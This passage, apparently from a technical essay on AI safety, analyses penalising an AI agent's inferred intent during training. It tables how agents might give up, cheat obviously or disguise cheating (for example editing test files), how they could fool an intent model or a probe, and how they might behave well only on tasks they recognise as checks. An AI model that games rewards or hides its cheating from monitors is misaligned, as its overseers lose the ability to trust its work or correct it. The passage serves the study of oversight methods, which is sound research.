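The formula could be adapted to an intent model, but the search that found it would be hard to repeat. The search needs a trustworthy score for each candidate's finished policy, and the original search used distance from expert demonstrations. For an intent penalty, people or hidden tests would have to judge 200 trained agents. If the intent model scored the agents instead, the search would select the formula whose agents best satisfied the intent model.

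#### Gating

Damani and colleagues multiply the two parts of their reward, so the discriminator's score counts only when an answer passes the test. Adding the parts instead worked about equally well on bug fixing but worse on the arithmetic puzzles, because a cheating answer still earned 1 for passing the test even when the discriminator recognized the cheating.

For multiplication to work, the discriminator's term should never be negative. If it averaged −0.5 among passing answers, raising the pass rate from 40% to 60% would lower the average reward from −0.2 to −0.3, so training would favor failure. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using D itself, which lies between 0 and 1.

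A gated intent penalty would be r_total = r_task·(1 − c(ĝ)), where c(ĝ) is again the unwantedness score. The table compares it with the subtracted penalty of weight 2 from the earlier coding example.

| Behavior | Average task reward | Unwantedness score | Subtracted penalty | Gated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Obvious cheating | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
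| Disguised cheating | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Gating removes the incentive to give up early, because an agent that accomplishes nothing earns no reward, even if its inferred goals look harmless. It might also have prevented the runs in which a coding model under a strong probe penalty stopped solving problems.

Gating is less effective than the subtracted penalty against cheating on hard problems. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.045 under gating, while obvious cheating earns 0.2. With the subtracted penalty, honest work still scores higher than obvious cheating (−0.15 against −0.6), although giving up scores about as well as honest work. Gating therefore needs an intent model that scores obvious cheating very close to 1. Neither method prevents disguised cheating.

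Fixed rules are a useful supplement. When Wu and colleagues removed theirs, the music model learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the discriminator was still part of the reward. Restoring only the rule against invalid output solved most of the problem. Increasing the discriminator's weight would probably have been a poor substitute, since doubling it with all the rules in place lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity. A comparable rule for a coding agent would give no reward to any program that modifies its test files.

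### An undecided intent model

In theory, successful imitation leaves the discriminator at 50% accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues treat accuracy near 50% as meaningful only if the policy is also solving more unseen problems. In some of their runs, mostly those with more frequent scoring, the learned reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell without any lasting improvement in problem-solving.

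This check is much weaker for an intent model because cheating also raises the task score. If an intent model used to score wanted and unwanted behavior differently but now scores all of an agent's behavior about the same, there are at least four possible explanations, and the training log may look the same under all of them.

| What has happened | Intent model still flags archived cheating | People find cheating in recent work | Agent cheats on tasks with weak tests |
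|---|---|---|---|
| The unwanted goal is gone | Yes | No | No |
| The agent disguises its cheating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The goal remains, but training offers no chance to act on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The intent model has forgotten what cheating looks like | No | Possibly | Possibly |

The agent has trained only against the intent model's scores on current work, and none of the checks in the last three columns uses those scores. The checks can still fail, because people can miss a good disguise and an agent that recognized the weakly tested tasks as a check could behave well on them.

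The ambiguity also rules out stabilizing methods such as C-GAIL, which pulls the discriminator's output toward ½. Doing the same to an intent model would make its output uncertain regardless of whether the agent's goal had changed.

### Resembling an expert and looking acceptable

Unlike an intent model, an imitation discriminator has a defense against disguises, because it learns from every difference between policy and expert, including how often something occurs. Suppose 60% of honest programs contain comments that explain the method, and the intent model treats such comments as a sign of honesty. An agent that adds them to every program gets a better score from the intent model each time. For an ideal imitation discriminator that looks only at comments, D* for a commented program is 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.375. This is below the 0.5 it would give if the agent commented as often as the expert,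 so the overused comments would count against the agent.

A developer could therefore train an imitation discriminator on honest demonstrations and use it alongside or instead of the intent penalty. The discriminator needs no extra labeling, and the arithmetic puzzle results suggest that it can suppress cheating even when some of the demonstrations include cheating.

The objection to imitation is that it would also penalize honest solutions that no demonstrator would write, a problem that grows as agents become more capable than the people they imitate. Damani and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing what the discriminator compares. In bug fixing, for instance, the discriminator never sees the model's reasoning, so that reasoning doesn't have to resemble a demonstrator's. But imitation only limits what the agent does and doesn't identify why the agent does it.

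### Sorting the methods

| Prospects for an intent penalty | Methods |
|---|---|
| Should carry over | Warming up the intent model; keeping an archive of labeled behavior; removing irrelevant inputs; fixed rules against known exploits |
| Need labels that the scheme lacks | Labeling reasoning by its answer; updating according to accuracy; several refits per policy update; searching for reward formulas |
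| Steady the training without making the inference truer | Gating; clipping; label smoothing (training toward less confident labels); update schedules without new labels; dropping flagged samples |

The methods in the first row help because they give the intent model better information or remove misleading information. They require someone to recognize some bad behavior when it occurs, but not to know the agent's current goal. Deliberately corrupted examples fall between the first two rows because a developer can make as many as needed, but only of known kinds of cheating.

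The methods in the last row are the easiest to adopt, and some prevent real damage. Gating, for example, keeps an agent from giving up. But these methods would stabilize training even when the intent model was wrong, so a developer who used only them would lose the oscillations that might have revealed the problem.

### A second inference method kept out of training

Developers can test the finished agent with a goal-inference method that was kept out of training, as long as its errors differ from those of the method used in training.

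An experiment from September 2026 shows how this can work. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, tried to make the reasoning that language models write down match what they compute internally. They used three tasks: questions that require an intermediate fact, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and two-digit multiplication. In each, a probe estimates whether the model internally uses a particular strategy, such as relying on the hint, and the program checks whether the written reasoning reports it. Two of their three training methods then use the reward

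r = r_task + λ·[1 if the two agree, otherwise 0]

with λ set to 1. The third, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on responses in which the two agree.

Hong and colleagues kept a different inference method out of training for each task. For the questions with an intermediate fact, the held-out method was a tool that translates activations partway through the network into words. For the hints, they compared the model's answers with and without the hint. For multiplication, they examined which earlier parts of the text the model used when adding up.

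Agreement rose on the held-out measure in all 27 combinations of three models, three tasks and three training methods. This is good evidence that the models had not merely learned to satisfy the probe. The size of the improvement is less reassuring, because in 19 of the 27 combinations agreement rose by less on the held-out measure than on the probe. The table shows agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2-9B with the training method that did best on the probe in each task.

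| Task | Improvement on the training probe | Improvement on the held-out measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate fact | 0.241 | 0.066 |
| Misleading hint | 0.155 | 0.113 |
| Multiplication | 0.111 | 0.018 |

The gap for Gemma doesn't prove that the model exploited the probe, because choosing the best method on the probe exaggerates the gap and the measures differ in sensitivity. Llama-3.1-8B often improved more on the held-out measure than on the probe. With one method on multiplication, it improved by 0.169 on the held-out measure and 0.063 on the probe. Still, a developer who looked only at the training probe would probably have overestimated the benefit for Gemma.

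To test what the models' answers depended on, Hong and colleagues also changed the intermediate products that a model had written down in the multiplication task and checked whether its output changed. Among problems where agreement had improved, the output changed 29% of the time before training and 72% afterward, so the models had started to use the steps they wrote. In the other two tasks, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training, which suggests that the models had changed what they reported but not how they reasoned.

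An intent penalty would be a harder test because a model can gain by concealing its intent. Hong and colleagues reward agreement whatever the strategy is, so a model gains nothing by appearing innocent. In one of their examples, a trained model is rewarded for admitting that it is following the hint, even though it has abandoned a correct answer to do so. Under an intent penalty, what misleads one method may also mislead another that depends on the same evidence. It would therefore be better to pair a probe with a comparison of behavior with and without an opportunity to cheat than to pair two probes trained on the same examples of deception. An agent would have to mislead the probe and the comparison in different ways.

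The held-out method also stops being independent if the developer uses it to choose among training runs. Suppose every run produces a disguised cheat, and each has a 10% chance of passing the held-out check by luck. A developer who discards the failures and tries again has a 65% chance of at least one pass in ten runs, and the agent that passes is no more honest than the others. How much a pass counts as evidence therefore depends on how many runs failed, and a developer who plans to retry after a failure needs another, unused check.
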